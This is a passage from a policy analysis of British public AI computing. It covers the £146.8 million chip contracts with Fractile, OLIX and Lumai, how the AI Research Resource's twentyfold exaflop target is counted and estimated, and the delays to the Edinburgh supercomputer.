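| Chip works on time | Receive payment and gain a well-known customer | Pays the agreed price | Gain new inference capacity |
| Chip fails | Lose the development costs | Keeps the purchase money | Go without until DSIT buys something else |
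| Chip works but comes late | Pay staff for longer before any income | Pays later, and may have power and space standing idle | Wait, perhaps for a chip that rivals have overtaken |

Ministers announced the scheme without specifying a payment schedule, a delivery deadline or a penalty for late delivery. If the contracts allow payments at earlier milestones, the Treasury carries more of the risk than the table suggests.

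The performance benchmark could also cause trouble. If DSIT fixed it in 2026, a chip could pass in 2028 and still be slower than Nvidia's chips at the time. If the benchmark rises with the market, a firm could build exactly what it planned and still not get paid, so its investors would have much less certainty than the word "commitment" implies.

### From £100 million to three contracts

Kendall admitted in November 2025 that £100 million "sounds small". In June 2026 DSIT raised the sum to £150 million and said it would award the money that summer. In its notice to possible hosts at the end of July, DSIT still called the AMC "upcoming" and expected a summer award.

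On 6 December 2026, more than two months after the summer ended, ministers announced contracts for Fractile, OLIX and Lumai worth £146.8 million in total. They did not explain the delay, though the government had changed in the meantime. The firms have between 13 and 16 months before the computer's first phase is due to open in early 2028, which is a short time for a new chip. A factory commonly needs several months to produce the first batch, and a serious fault can mean changing the design and starting again, so at least some of the designs must already be nearly finished.

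Business Quarter noted that the government had not disclosed how much each firm would receive. An equal split would give each about £49 million. Ministers said in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) that the contracts would create 450 jobs. That is about £326,000 of public money per job, which would be expensive for a job-creation scheme, but the government also gets computers for the money.

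### Fractile, OLIX and Lumai

The three firms are trying to make inference faster and cheaper in different ways.

Fractile, which has offices in London and Bristol, is trying to reduce the memory delay that slows inference. Its approach is to do the arithmetic beside the stored numbers, or within the memory itself, so that data travels a much shorter distance. The drawback of this general approach is that very fast memory takes up a lot of space on a chip, so a large model may need many chips. Fractile also writes software and does machine learning research. It raised £165 million in May 2026 and more than £500 million in November, in a round that valued it at over £5 billion. Its chips were still in development at that point. In the Cabinet Office announcement, the British Business Bank's chief investment officer explained the bank's investment and said the team "are building" them.

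OLIX is a younger company, which James Dacombe founded in London in 2024. By the summer of 2026 it was worth more than $1 billion. It is developing a family of inference chips that each handle a different part of a model's work, an arrangement the Cabinet Office compared to a factory production line. One chip might process the user's question and pass its results to another that generates the answer. Each chip can be simpler and more efficient than one that does everything. But AI models change quickly, and a chip built for one step could be of little use if the next generation of models works differently. The government announced no date for the first deliveries.

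Lumai, a spin-out from the University of Oxford, calculates with light. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is multiplying long lists of numbers together and adding up the results. An optical processor can represent one list as the brightness of many small beams, and the other as the fraction of each beam that a filter lets through. The brightness of each filtered beam is then the product of two numbers, and a lens adds the products by gathering the beams onto a detector. Lumai sends its beams through three-dimensional space instead of along channels in a flat chip, so that it can do many calculations at once.

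Light can do this with very little energy, but its brightness is hard to control exactly, and converting between electronic signals and light uses some of the energy saved. Inference suits the technology better than scientific simulation because it tolerates small errors. DSIT credited Lumai with better performance and energy efficiency than conventional silicon but published no measurements.

Lumai seems the closest of the three to a usable product. Its contract is for a named server, Iris, and Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology* describes ARIA's decision to install Lumai's hardware as a world first. In December the Cabinet Office said the lab was already running real workloads on British hardware, without saying whose. But a test lab can tolerate faults that would be a serious nuisance in a national service with hundreds of users,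 and none of the three firms had yet supplied such a service.

### Whether researchers will be worse off

The £146.8 million is about two thirds of what ministers budgeted for Isambard-AI. DSIT could have spent it on more of the kinds of chips researchers already know how to use, and a scientist waiting for computing time might reasonably prefer that.

Such a user needs more than speed in a test. Business Quarter lists software compatibility, reliability and manufacturing capacity among the factors that will decide whether other customers adopt the new hardware, and the first two matter just as much in a university. A chip might run one popular language model very fast but fail on the unusual program that a biologist wrote last year. Wider use of the AIRR for industry could make such problems worse if DSIT came to judge the machine by how well it advertised British firms.

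DSIT has some good answers to this view. Researchers can fall back on the established hardware in the computer's core, and payment on performance should keep out new hardware that plainly doesn't work. If the chips perform as the firms hope, the researchers who bear the risks of the experiment will also benefit from it, because they will be able to run models faster or more often for the same electricity.

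Whether the gamble is reasonable depends on its size. If DSIT spends £150 million, it risks a fifth of the budget and could still build an ordinary AI computer if the chips fail. If it spends the full £400 million, it risks more than half. DSIT plans to place the £250 million order later, so it could wait to see how the first chips perform. That would be wise, but the computer's two phases are only about two years apart, which leaves little time to learn from the first before ordering the second.

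### Foreign chips and foreign factories

The computer will probably still depend on foreign chips, because the obvious candidates to supply its core are the American companies behind Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith. Even if British firms won the whole £250 million on top of their present contracts, they would get just over half of the budget, and the machine could not do general-purpose work without the rest.

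British-designed chips are usually made abroad too. Britain has no plant that can make the most advanced processors, and most of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. DSIT acknowledged in the plan that the most advanced production is concentrated in a few places and hard for small firms to use. It proposed to improve access to overseas factories through international partnerships, and Kendall wrote that Britain would not try to "replicate every part of global supply chains".

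This does not seriously weaken the economic argument. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company by designing chips that other firms manufacture, and Arm, which DSIT described as Britain's most valuable company, earned its money by licensing designs. Much of the profit and many of the best jobs are in design. The security argument is weaker, because a war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off British-designed chips as well as American ones. Lumai might be less exposed because part of its processor is optical, but its servers still need ordinary electronics.

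Design work can also move abroad or change owners, and ministers announced the December contracts without any condition that the firms stay in Britain. The Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm. In 2024 it also bought Graphcore, a Bristol designer of AI chips that had once been worth $2.8 billion but had struggled to win customers from Nvidia. Ministers could argue that a large early order might have saved a firm like Graphcore. A sceptic would answer that one government order doesn't remove the difficulty of selling even a good chip against a rival whose software customers already use.

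### The state as shareholder and customer

The Sovereign AI Fund, which the UK government described as a venture capital fund with "the muscle of the state behind it", opened in April 2026. In the *Dame Chi Onwurah Tech Sovereignty Letter Response*, a reply to the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, DSIT said the fund would invest in potential global winners and ensure they had "a stake in Britain". The fund made its fifth equity investment, in OLIX, in the summer and invested in Fractile on 11 November. By 6 December, both companies had government contracts.

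This creates a conflict of interest. An order from the state makes its own shares more valuable, and officials deciding whether a late or disappointing chip passes the test may know that refusing it would hurt a company the government partly owns. A rival without state investment could also wonder whether the competition was fair. If Fractile's chip failed, the government would keep the purchase money but could still lose some or all of its investment.

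DSIT intended the two roles to work together. It wrote in the plan that the fund would help test new technologies and "build a pipeline" into public computers, including the AIRR. If a public order makes one of the fund's companies very successful, taxpayers share in the gain, which they wouldn't after an ordinary purchase. Lumai won a contract without any announced investment from the fund, so state ownership was evidently not a requirement.

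The government's share of Fractile is also likely to be small. Even the whole Sovereign AI Fund, at £560 million after October's increase, could buy only about 11% of a company worth £5 billion, and it has other companies to support. CapitalG (the growth fund of Google's parent company), Lightspeed and Redpoint also joined the November round, which suggests that Fractile's value did not depend on government favour. Still, the announcements of the contracts and investments do not explain how officials kept the two decisions separate. Publishing the technical requirements and test results would address much of the suspicion, though the firms might object that rivals would learn too much.

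Another doubt is whether Fractile needed the money. The AMC is supposed to help firms that cannot raise money without a customer, but Fractile had raised more than £500 million before the government announced its contract, and an order of around £49 million would be less than a tenth of that. Perhaps investors were counting on the order, since the AMC had been public for a year. It seems more likely that Fractile benefits mainly from having demanding users and being able to name a national laboratory as a customer. The money may matter much more to Lumai, a smaller company with a more unusual technology.

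### The Anthropic shutdown and the case for sovereignty

On 12 June 2026, four days after DSIT published the plan, the American company Anthropic cut off its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gave supporters of British AI a vivid example for their case. The Trump administration had ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to deny the models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the order, and that the company had shut out every customer to ensure it complied. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described the episode as an escalation of an existing dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

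British companies had just begun to build on the models. The order made no exception for allies, and few people in Britain would have expected it a week earlier. Andy Hazell, who works with users of Isambard-AI, wrote for the University of Bristol that this was "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event", because anyone who rents AI from abroad can have it switched off by someone else.

The Fable 5 shutdown is a much stronger argument for public computers and British models than for British-designed chips. A British chip would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic controls the model and decides who can use it. Users who lost access needed another model, either a British one or one whose weights anybody can download, and a computer in Britain to run it on. Isambard-AI could have run such a model on its American chips. Hazell's example of a remedy was a coding model that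 the British firm Cosine is training with support from the Sovereign AI programme.

The case for British chips depends on a different emergency, in which the United States restricts the sale of AI chips to Britain or a manufacturer stops providing spare parts and software updates. This is plausible, since the United States already controls exports of such chips to other countries. But machines already installed would keep working for a time, so the damage would build up over years. British designs would then help only if foreign factories kept making them, and American export rules can apply to chips made abroad with American technology.

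Narayan did not claim that Britain could escape this. According to Hazell, Narayan told London Tech Week that sovereignty meant having enough leverage to make one's own choices and did not require owning every layer of the technology. Another DSIT official, Oliver Ilott, said he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy overseas models. Their aim is more realistic than self-sufficiency, but it makes the security argument depend on the commercial one. Britain would gain leverage from its chips only if data centres in other countries came to rely on them. In December 2026, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai had not yet delivered their hardware to the AIRR.

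## Whether the plan can meet the twentyfold target

In the Compute Roadmap of July 2025, DSIT promised to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaflops to 420 by 2030. A rough estimate from public figures puts the likely total between about 120 and 425. The AIRR would reach the top of that range only if the new supercomputer used all the electricity DSIT has in mind for it, ran on chips much more efficient than those on sale in 2026, and opened on time. A change in how officials count capacity could also close much of the gap to the target without giving researchers any more computing power.

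### Twenty times what?

Matt Clifford recommended in January 2025 that the AIRR grow "by at least 20x by 2030", but the Action Plan, published by DSIT, gave no starting figure. DSIT accepted the recommendation in its official response and said the work would end in the 2030/31 financial year, which could mean as late as March 2031, but it gave no starting figure either. Two months later, in the UK government's public notice *Expanding the AI Research Resource* (2025), ministers asked companies how to meet the target, again without giving a baseline.

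The baseline matters because Isambard-AI was unfinished in 2024. In January 2026, DSIT put Britain's 2024 capacity at 2 exaflops, which is consistent with the machines running that year. The online map *UK public-sector AI compute* lists Dawn at about 1 exaflop, and the first 168 chips of Isambard-AI would have added about 0.7. Twenty times 2 exaflops is only 40, and the AIRR would have had most of that capacity once Isambard-AI and Zenith were running.

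Clifford and DSIT probably meant the larger figure. The official response already described the Bristol and Cambridge machines together as the AIRR that researchers would use in 2025. DSIT committed to the larger figure in the roadmap, where the closing timetable promises "over 20x of 2025 capacity levels". DSIT could have chosen a target a tenth as large and still claimed to have followed Clifford's advice, so it deserves some credit.

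The AI Hardware Plan omits the twentyfold promise, which ministers were still repeating in the spring of 2026. In June, DSIT wrote of "a major scaling up" of public AI compute but did not mention 420 exaflops or give a capacity for the new supercomputer. The UK government said only that the machine would be among the most advanced in the world. In July, DSIT told possible hosts how many megawatts it would need, but not how many exaflops it should supply. When ministers announced the first chip contracts in December, they gave a price, an estimate of jobs and a start date, as EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) reported, but they again gave no capacity.

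The government has not withdrawn the target. But in the roadmap, DSIT tied it to the £750 million for later AIRR projects, which probably now pays for the new machine. That one computer would therefore have to supply most of the increase.

### How DSIT arrived at 21

Isambard-AI accounts for nearly all of the 21 exaflops, since Nvidia's ratings for its chips add up to 21.6. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* confirms that the figure of just over 21 is for calculations with 8-bit numbers, and gives just over 0.25 exaflops for the same machine with the 64-bit numbers used in scientific simulation.

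Nvidia also assumes sparsity in its rating, meaning that many of the numbers in a model are zero. A chip can save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips get the full benefit only when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. The chip then does half the multiplications, but Nvidia counts the skipped ones too, which doubles the rating. Few models naturally have zeros in this pattern. Developers have to set numbers to zero and usually train the model further to restore its accuracy, which many don't think is worth the trouble.

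Without sparsity, Isambard-AI's peak falls to 10.8 exaflops. A team that trains its model with 16-bit numbers, as many still do, has at most 5.4. Real programs run even slower because chips wait for data and for one another, and a well-tuned training run often achieves between 30% and 50% of the peak. Such a team would get roughly 2 of the 21 exaflops that ministers say the machine has.

DSIT illustrated the 21 exaflops by saying that a billion people with calculators would need 665.45 years to match one second of the AIRR's work. Dropping the assumption about zeros cuts that to about 333 years, so the two decimal places overstate the figure's precision.

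Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the chips in Isambard-AI cannot. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, which is enough to run some finished models but makes training harder. Rating a chip at 4 bits instead of 8 typically at least doubles the figure. In October 2025, Nvidia said that two planned American government supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, would together have 110,000 of its Blackwell chips and 2,200 AI exaflops. That is 20,000 trillion calculations a second for each chip, which is Blackwell's 4-bit rating with sparsity. At 8 bits, the two computers would have about 1,100 AI exaflops.

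DSIT's roadmap defines an exaflop but does not specify the precision. If DSIT kept Isambard-AI's figure at 21 exaflops and counted the new machine at 4 bits, it could report much faster growth, but the change in precision would not give a biologist training a model at 16 bits any more computing power.

### Estimating the missing 399 exaflops

DSIT has not published an estimate of how the AIRR will get from 21 to 420. The estimate below is unofficial and rough. It measures every machine's performance at 8-bit precision with sparsity, as DSIT did for the 21, and assumes that Isambard-AI will still be running in 2030, when it will be about five years old.

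Zenith, the sixfold expansion at Cambridge, closes only a little of the gap. It adds about 10 exaflops if Dawn supplied all 2 exaflops in 2024, or about 5 if Dawn has 1.

The AIRR cloud might add more capacity. Its budget of about £214 million, excluding VAT, would pay for about 4,100 H100 chips running continuously for three years, or 16 exaflops, at an assumed £2 per chip-hour. Newer chips might provide 32 exaflops for the same money. But the contract is due to end in March 2029, so the rented capacity will be gone before 2030 unless DSIT uses its option to extend the contract by a year or signs another one.

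That leaves about 360 to 390 exaflops for the new supercomputer, and its core of established hardware could supply only a fraction of them. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is rated at 0.72 exaflops and, on a common estimate, costs about £2.6 million. If a new data centre took £200 million to £300 million of the £350 million set aside for the core and building, the rest would buy 14 to 42 exaflops at that price. Even the full £350 million would buy only 97 exaflops. Most of the increase would have to come from cheaper future chips and from the £400 million of specialised hardware.

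Electricity gives another way to check the total. Clifford's Action Plan predicts in a footnote that by 2030 a pound will buy eight times as much AI computing, and that each calculation will need a quarter of the power. Isambard-AI has a 5MW site, so a machine with twenty times its capacity would need 25MW at that efficiency, the midpoint of the 20 to 30MW that DSIT wants for the new machine. DSIT may have worked from the same assumption, although it has not said so.

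Chips on sale in 2026 fall far short of that fourfold gain at the same precision. The next table assumes that 80% of a site's electricity reaches the racks and the rest goes on cooling and other equipment. Nvidia's March 2025 figures for the two Rubin designs exclude sparsity, so the table doubles them to match DSIT's method for Isambard-AI. The rack power figures are approximate.

| Hardware | Exaflops per rack | Power per rack | Exaflops per MW of site power |
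|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Not applicable | 5MW for the site | 4.2 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, on sale | 0.72 | 120kW | 4.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin, planned for late 2026 | 2.4 | 200kW | 9.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, planned for late 2027 | 10 | 600kW | 13.3 |

The low case assumes a 20MW machine that delivers 4.8 exaflops per megawatt. Rubin would score the same without the doubling for sparsity, and the specialised chips might score less than Nvidia's, so this figure is possible even for a computer that DSIT will finish in 2029 or 2030. The high case assumes that the 10MW first phase matches Rubin, the other 20MW matches Rubin Ultra, and the specialised chips perform as well as Nvidia's.

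| Source of capacity in 2030 | Low case (exaflops) | High case (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Zenith | 5 | 10 |
| AIRR cloud | 0 | 32 |
| New supercomputer | 96 | 363 |
| Total | 122 | 426 |

In the low case the AIRR grows about sixfold, and in the high case it just passes the target. The high case would require each exaflop to cost about £1.9 million, roughly half the price of Blackwell, assuming the host already had a building and DSIT could spend £700 million on computing hardware. Chips that come out after Rubin Ultra could do better, but they would have to arrive in time for a service due to open by March 2030. If the second phase slipped past 2030, the AIRR would have only about 75 to 160 exaflops.

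Meeting the target is therefore possible but unlikely if compute is counted consistently, because several favourable assumptions would all have to hold. Counting at a lower precision could make it look easy. The high-case supercomputer would reach about 181 exaflops at 8 bits without sparsity, 363 with it, and about 544 at 4 bits on Nvidia's announced ratings. DSIT could use the 4-bit figure to announce that this one machine had beaten 420 exaflops, and the claim would be hard to assess unless DSIT also published the precision and the treatment of sparsity.

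### Why exaflops suit inference chips badly

The specialised chips could make the AIRR much more useful while adding little to its exaflops, because exaflops measure peak arithmetic speed, but inference is often limited by how quickly chips can get data from memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. If it runs on one of Isambard-AI's chips, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes for each token (a short piece of text) it writes. Its memory can deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion calculations, so the chip does about 8 trillion calculations a second, only 0.4% of its peak without sparsity. Operators can use more of that capacity by answering many users at once, so that each read of the memory serves several answers, but the speed of a long answer to one person still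 depends mainly on the speed of the memory.

A chip that could read its memory ten times as fast might generate text nearly ten times as fast for a single user, even if its peak rating were no higher than Nvidia's. Fractile is trying to gain speed this way. Lumai's optical processor is even harder to measure against the target, because light of varying brightness has no fixed number of bits and its accuracy depends on how precisely the equipment can control and measure the beams.

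This gives DSIT a choice it did not face when it set the target. If its main aim were to reach 420 exaflops, it would make sense to spend the £400 million for specialised hardware on the chips with the highest ratings per pound, probably from an established American company. Choosing chips for fast, cheap inference instead might leave it further from the target. The AI Hardware Plan favours inference, which may be one reason it omits the target.

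DSIT already knew that peak ratings were a poor guide to buying computers. In the roadmap that set the target, it said UKRI would build a Living Benchmarks Library, an open collection of real research programs for testing hardware. It wanted to base purchases on what researchers need, "not theoretical metrics", and to stop new kinds of chips losing competitions because the tests were designed around existing chips.

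Speed on those programs would be a better measure for the new supercomputer too. DSIT could publish how long the machine takes to train a standard model, how many answers it produces each second with an acceptable delay, and how much electricity each answer uses. MLPerf, a set of public tests used by the chip industry, covers much of this. The results would still depend on which programs DSIT chose, but a company couldn't double its score by counting multiplications by zero that its chips skip.

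Researchers also need to know how much of the machine they can use. A computer with a high rating is of little help if its software often fails or most of its time goes to one group of users. DSIT could show this by reporting the chip-hours delivered to each group, separately for each kind of chip. The typical wait between applying for time and running a first job would show whether supply was keeping up with demand. Surveys can give some evidence of results. According to Salmon, around two fifths of AIRR users in the London Economics evaluation said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. That is encouraging, although the users were judging their own work and some would probably have found another computer without AIRR.

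### Machines abroad

In July 2025 ministers said in the UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs, economic growth* that the expanded AIRR would be "vastly more powerful" than the world's leading supercomputers of the time. The fastest of those was El Capitan, an American government machine with 44,544 AMD chips and about 175 exaflops, counted at 8 bits with sparsity. The British target of 420 exaflops is about 2.4 times as much, which would be a large lead but not a vast one. Britain would not have that capacity until 2030, while El Capitan was already running in 2025.

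JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, can be compared more directly with Isambard-AI because both use the same type of Nvidia chip. JUPITER has about 24,000 of these chips, or around 95 exaflops on DSIT's method, more than four times Isambard-AI's total. If the AIRR ended up near the low case, all its machines together would have only slightly more capacity in 2030 than JUPITER had in 2026.

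Europe is also buying more. In September 2026 EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, chose the French state-owned firm Bull to lead a €387 million contract for LUMI-AI in Finland (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The contract is worth less than half the budget of the new British supercomputer, but EuroHPC had a lead supplier while DSIT was still looking for a host. Britain belongs to EuroHPC, and British researchers already have access to some of its machines, so European progress is partly good news for them.

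Private companies operate on a much larger scale. In April 2026 the map used estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to compare the British target with the largest AI data centres in the United States and China. The American sites had the equivalent of 4.1 million H100s, or about 16,400 exaflops, nearly forty times what the AIRR is supposed to have in 2030. The Chinese total, which covered only one Alibaba site, was about 526 exaflops. According to the map, these are not like-for-like comparisons, since researchers cannot simply apply for time in a company's data centre. But they show that 420 exaflops would not let British academics train models on the scale of the leading AI companies.

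Even within Britain, the AIRR could meet its target and still supply a smaller share of the computing the country needs. At 420 exaflops it would have the capacity of about 106,000 H100s, which could supply around 930 million chip-hours a year. That is less than 0.1% of the 1.1 trillion hours that Technopolis expects Britain to need in 2031. Isambard-AI alone can supply a larger share of current demand. Clifford had warned that Britain would have to "run to stand still", and his Action Plan assumed that AI's computing needs would grow fourfold each year. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion would cover a little over two years of growth.

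## The view that the plan repeats a stop-start record

The AIRR will reach its planned size only if ministers keep paying for the new supercomputer until it opens. Critics of British compute policy doubt this will happen, given the record. In their view, governments announce a large computer when they want publicity, drop it when money runs short, and start again later with a new opening date.

The record since 2025 supports only part of this charge. Ministers have not openly cancelled any of the large pledges they made that year. But most of the projects are late, and the Edinburgh computer, which Labour had already cancelled once, is about a year behind.

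### The critics' case

The best-known criticism is *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (Coveney and Highfield, 2024), published in August 2024, about a week after news of the cancellation. Peter Coveney directs a centre for computational science at University College London, and Roger Highfield is science director of the Science Museum. They criticised the original promise as harshly as its withdrawal. They called the Conservatives' plan a "hallucination", the usual word for false statements by AI models, because it had never been clear where all the money would come from. They also wrote that the United States, China, Japan and Germany had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale machines.

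They also thought ministers had misunderstood what the machines were for. Many simulations run on the same GPUs as AI, and some can use more than 40,000 at once, yet policymakers had kept researchers who run simulations at a distance from Isambard-AI. The complaint was reasonable, though Coveney had a professional interest in making it because his own field involves simulating blood flow.

Their claim that cloud computing was far too weak has held up less well, because private AI data centres are now much larger than any public supercomputer. Their worries about its cost and about confidential data still apply. They wanted a plan for hardware, software and trained people instead of another review, and they wanted it to last for decades, whoever was in office.

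The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, later supported much of this history. It found that several reviews since 2020 had called for a large increase in supercomputing power, but that DSIT and its predecessors did not fund one until 2025. A review recommended a replacement plan in 2021, but the government did not publish it until July 2025. UKRI and its parent department had commissioned a business case for an exascale computer before that review but never approved it, so the 2024 cancellation was at least the second time that officials had worked on such a machine and stopped.

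UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, did not really dispute this when the Public Accounts Committee questioned him in June 2026. He said UKRI had seen the need in good time and written a business case, but there "just was not enough fiscal headroom".

Industry's later complaints were more about slow delivery. In January 2026, City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) reported that data centre developers often waited eight to ten years for a grid connection. Ground preparation had begun at only one of the first four AI Growth Zones, the government's special areas for private data centres. Stuart Abbott of the data storage firm VAST Data warned of an "AI sugar rush" unless ministers treated computing as lasting economic infrastructure. The new AIRR machine needs 20 to 30MW from the same grid, so it could suffer the same delays, though none of this shows that ministers were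 abandoning public supercomputers.

### What an interruption costs

Supercomputers have a useful life of around five years, according to the National Audit Office, after which manufacturers become unwilling to support them. If a replacement is two years late, researchers have to use an obsolete machine or go without. ARCHER2 was the 22nd fastest computer in the world when it opened in November 2021, and by March 2026 it had fallen to 88th. It would have started in 13th place if it had opened in May 2020 as planned. Steady funding would not have prevented that delay, though, because the new hardware and software needed much more testing than expected.

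Withdrawn funding can also leave buildings idle. Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025) noted that Edinburgh had already built its £31 million facility when Labour withdrew the money. The university had also paid for a 30MW grid connection. A new connection can take several years, and the National Audit Office concluded that the restored computer could start in 2027 only because this one was already in place. Even so, other universities may take the 2024 withdrawal as a warning against spending their own money early. That would be awkward for the government, which is now asking possible hosts of the AIRR machine to offer buildings and power.

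The effect on staff is harder to measure. A large computer needs engineers to keep it running and programmers to adapt scientific software to it, and private firms are keen to hire both. If a project stops, these staff have good reason to leave, and restoring the budget doesn't bring them back. The National Quantum Computing Centre, another public facility, is a partial comparison. It struggled to recruit and keep staff, partly because the research council that oversees it froze hiring for a year from September 2024.

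Suppliers also spend time and money before they win a contract. In October 2025, UKRI (2025) invited manufacturers to meetings of up to two hours about the Edinburgh computer, to be held at a conference in St Louis the following month. It estimated that the formal tender would appear on 4 February 2026. Nearly six months after that date, it told them to disregard that plan. A company with other customers might reasonably respond by charging more or sending its best engineers elsewhere.

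Waiting has some benefits, however. Chips improve, so the same money buys a faster machine later. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, was disappointed that Britain had not moved faster. But he wrote in the autumn newsletter of EPCC (2026) that the delay had given scientists time to adapt many widely used programs to GPUs, so several important ones should work on the new computer from its first day.

### Edinburgh since June 2025

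When Rachel Reeves restored the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million, the government expected the computer to start in early 2027. By March 2026, the expected start had slipped to December 2027, with access for researchers in early 2028. In the autumn, EPCC still expected the service to begin in the first quarter of 2028.

Construction has gone fairly well. According to EPCC, the project was on schedule in the autumn. The University of Edinburgh's *CR4 Supercomputer Preparation Project* records a £53.6 million contract with Robertson Construction, which was due on site on 25 May 2026. The work will raise the power available in one computer room from 6MW to 30MW, of which the supercomputer can use 24MW. Cooling and electrical equipment will fill about 70% of the building.

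The schedule has little slack, though. The builder's contract runs until 17 December 2027, the month the computer is supposed to be switched on. Engineers need time to install and test a machine of this size, so the builder will have to hand over the computer room before finishing everything else. EPCC may have meant this handover when it said in June that the site would be finished in the autumn of 2027. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late, and a delay a quarter as long would push the new service into the summer of 2028.

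On 30 July 2026, UKRI (2026) announced that it would not go ahead with the planned tender for the computer, citing government guidance on national security. It had decided that the contract was exempt from the Procurement Act 2023, which governs most public purchases in Britain. UKRI did not explain what the security concern was.

UKRI had only moved the purchase outside the ordinary rules, though this looked like another cancellation. EPCC reported that procurement began at the end of July, run by a group that Parsons chaired. It expected to name the winner in early 2027. EPCC had never before taken part in buying a national supercomputer, and Parsons hoped its involvement would make for a quicker start. By early December, no supplier had been announced.

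The change makes the purchase harder to follow, because UKRI no longer has to publish the notices that would show what it is asking for and how it will choose. The exemption may also protect the timetable, because a losing bidder will probably find it harder to hold up the contract in court. If UKRI signs early in 2027, the manufacturer will have less than a year to deliver the computer before the planned switch-on.

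### The gap after ARCHER2

Researchers at Edinburgh face an interruption even if the new computer arrives on time. The user guide for ARCHER2 (2026) listed 20 November 2026 as the last day of access to the old machine, at least 13 months before its replacement starts. Parsons wrote that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close it so early.

Chapman told MPs that users would notice no gap. UKRI had paid for several smaller systems, which he said would together provide more computing capacity from November than ARCHER2 did. The total may be higher, but some projects could still be hard to move. ARCHER2 was built around general-purpose processors, so some of its programs will not run well on GPUs without a lot of work.

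The arrangements also came late for people planning new research. In *Applying to use high performance computing services*, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), part of UKRI, told applicants who needed a similar machine after November to select ARCHER2 on the form anyway, and said it would find them a suitable computer once UKRI had confirmed the details. By then, UKRI had told some existing projects that they would move to the new National Compute Resources, the programme that also paid for part of Zenith. A team that moves there and then transfers to Edinburgh in 2028 will have changed computers twice in about 16 months.

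### The restored machine and the cancelled one

Labour brought the project back with a budget of up to £750 million, down from £800 million. The earlier figure may have covered different costs, so the new project is not necessarily cheaper. UKRI expected the hardware to take £300 million to £330 million of the new budget, including VAT. Electricity could cost another £210 million over the five years of operation that the budget covers, if the computer used its full 24MW at 20p per kilowatt-hour. Subtracting these costs and the building contract would leave roughly £150 million to £190 million for staff, contingency and other costs.

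It is also unclear whether the restored computer will be as fast as the exascale machine the Conservatives promised. In June 2026, EPCC promised at least exascale speed, about fifty times that of ARCHER2. Three months earlier, the National Audit Office had written that the computer would reach exascale only "in the best-case scenario". Two weeks before EPCC's announcement, Chapman told MPs that he could not give a speed until UKRI had bought the hardware, but that the computer would be in the world's top 50. Isambard-AI ranks 15th without coming near exascale, so the new computer could make the top 50 and still be far slower than EPCC promised.

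The clearest loss is time, since the cancelled computer was due to start operating in 2025 and the restored one in early 2028, more than two years later. Some of that delay might have happened anyway. The earlier project had not yet secured its funding or begun installing a machine, and ARCHER2's history suggests that the earlier project's dates were optimistic.

### Promised and actual dates

The table covers the main pledges since 2023. The third column gives the first date that the government or UKRI set for each project.

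| Pledge | Sum | First promised date | Actual or current date | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | £225m | Summer 2024 | July 2025 | Operating |
| Edinburgh, first version | £800m | 2025 | None | Withdrawn in August 2024 |
| AIRR second phase of 2023 | £500m | None given | None | Withdrawn in August 2024 |
| Machine to double the AIRR | No price given | Site and suppliers in 2025 | None given | Possibly replaced by the 2026 machine |
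| Edinburgh, second version | Up to £750m | Early 2027 | First quarter of 2028 | Building under construction, no hardware supplier announced |
| AIRR cloud | £250m | Contract in March 2026 | None given | Not yet in place at the end of July |
| Zenith | £36m | Spring 2026 | Launched in June, early access from August | Operating |
| AMC award | £100m, later £150m | Summer 2026 | 6 December 2026 | Contracts worth £146.8m |
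| New AIRR machine | £750m | First phase early 2028, full service 2029–30 | Unchanged | Funded, no host announced |

Two of these projects stopped outright, both in August 2024. Since then the usual problem has been delay, from a few months for Zenith and the chip contracts to about a year for Edinburgh. The doubling machine may be an exception, and quietly dropping it would be closer to the behaviour that Coveney and Highfield complained about.

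The new AIRR machine has the best record in the table only because its first deadline has not arrived.

### What supporters can say in reply

Supporters can point out that two AI machines have opened since the middle of 2025. They can also cite the official evaluators of the AIRR, who, according to Salmon, called the speed and efficiency of Bristol and Cambridge in setting up Isambard-AI and Dawn "remarkable" by the standards of government infrastructure. Isambard-AI was a year late, but its target date was unusually ambitious.

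Unlike the 2023 promises, the pledges of 2025 have also survived a change of prime minister. This was an easier test, though, because Andy Burnham inherited his own party's plans, while the projects Labour cancelled in 2024 were Conservative ones. Ministers tend to be less embarrassed about dropping an opponent's promise than one they have defended for a year.

Budgets are more secure than they were. The money for both large programmes comes from a Spending Review that sets investment budgets to March 2030. The Treasury has also allowed DSIT to move 1.5% of its total spending from one year to another, so a project need not lose its funding if a building is late. UKRI had good reason to want this flexibility. Between November 2023 and July 2025, it did not let projects in its main infrastructure fund bring spending forward, even though others were running slowly, and the fund spent £81 million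 less than planned.

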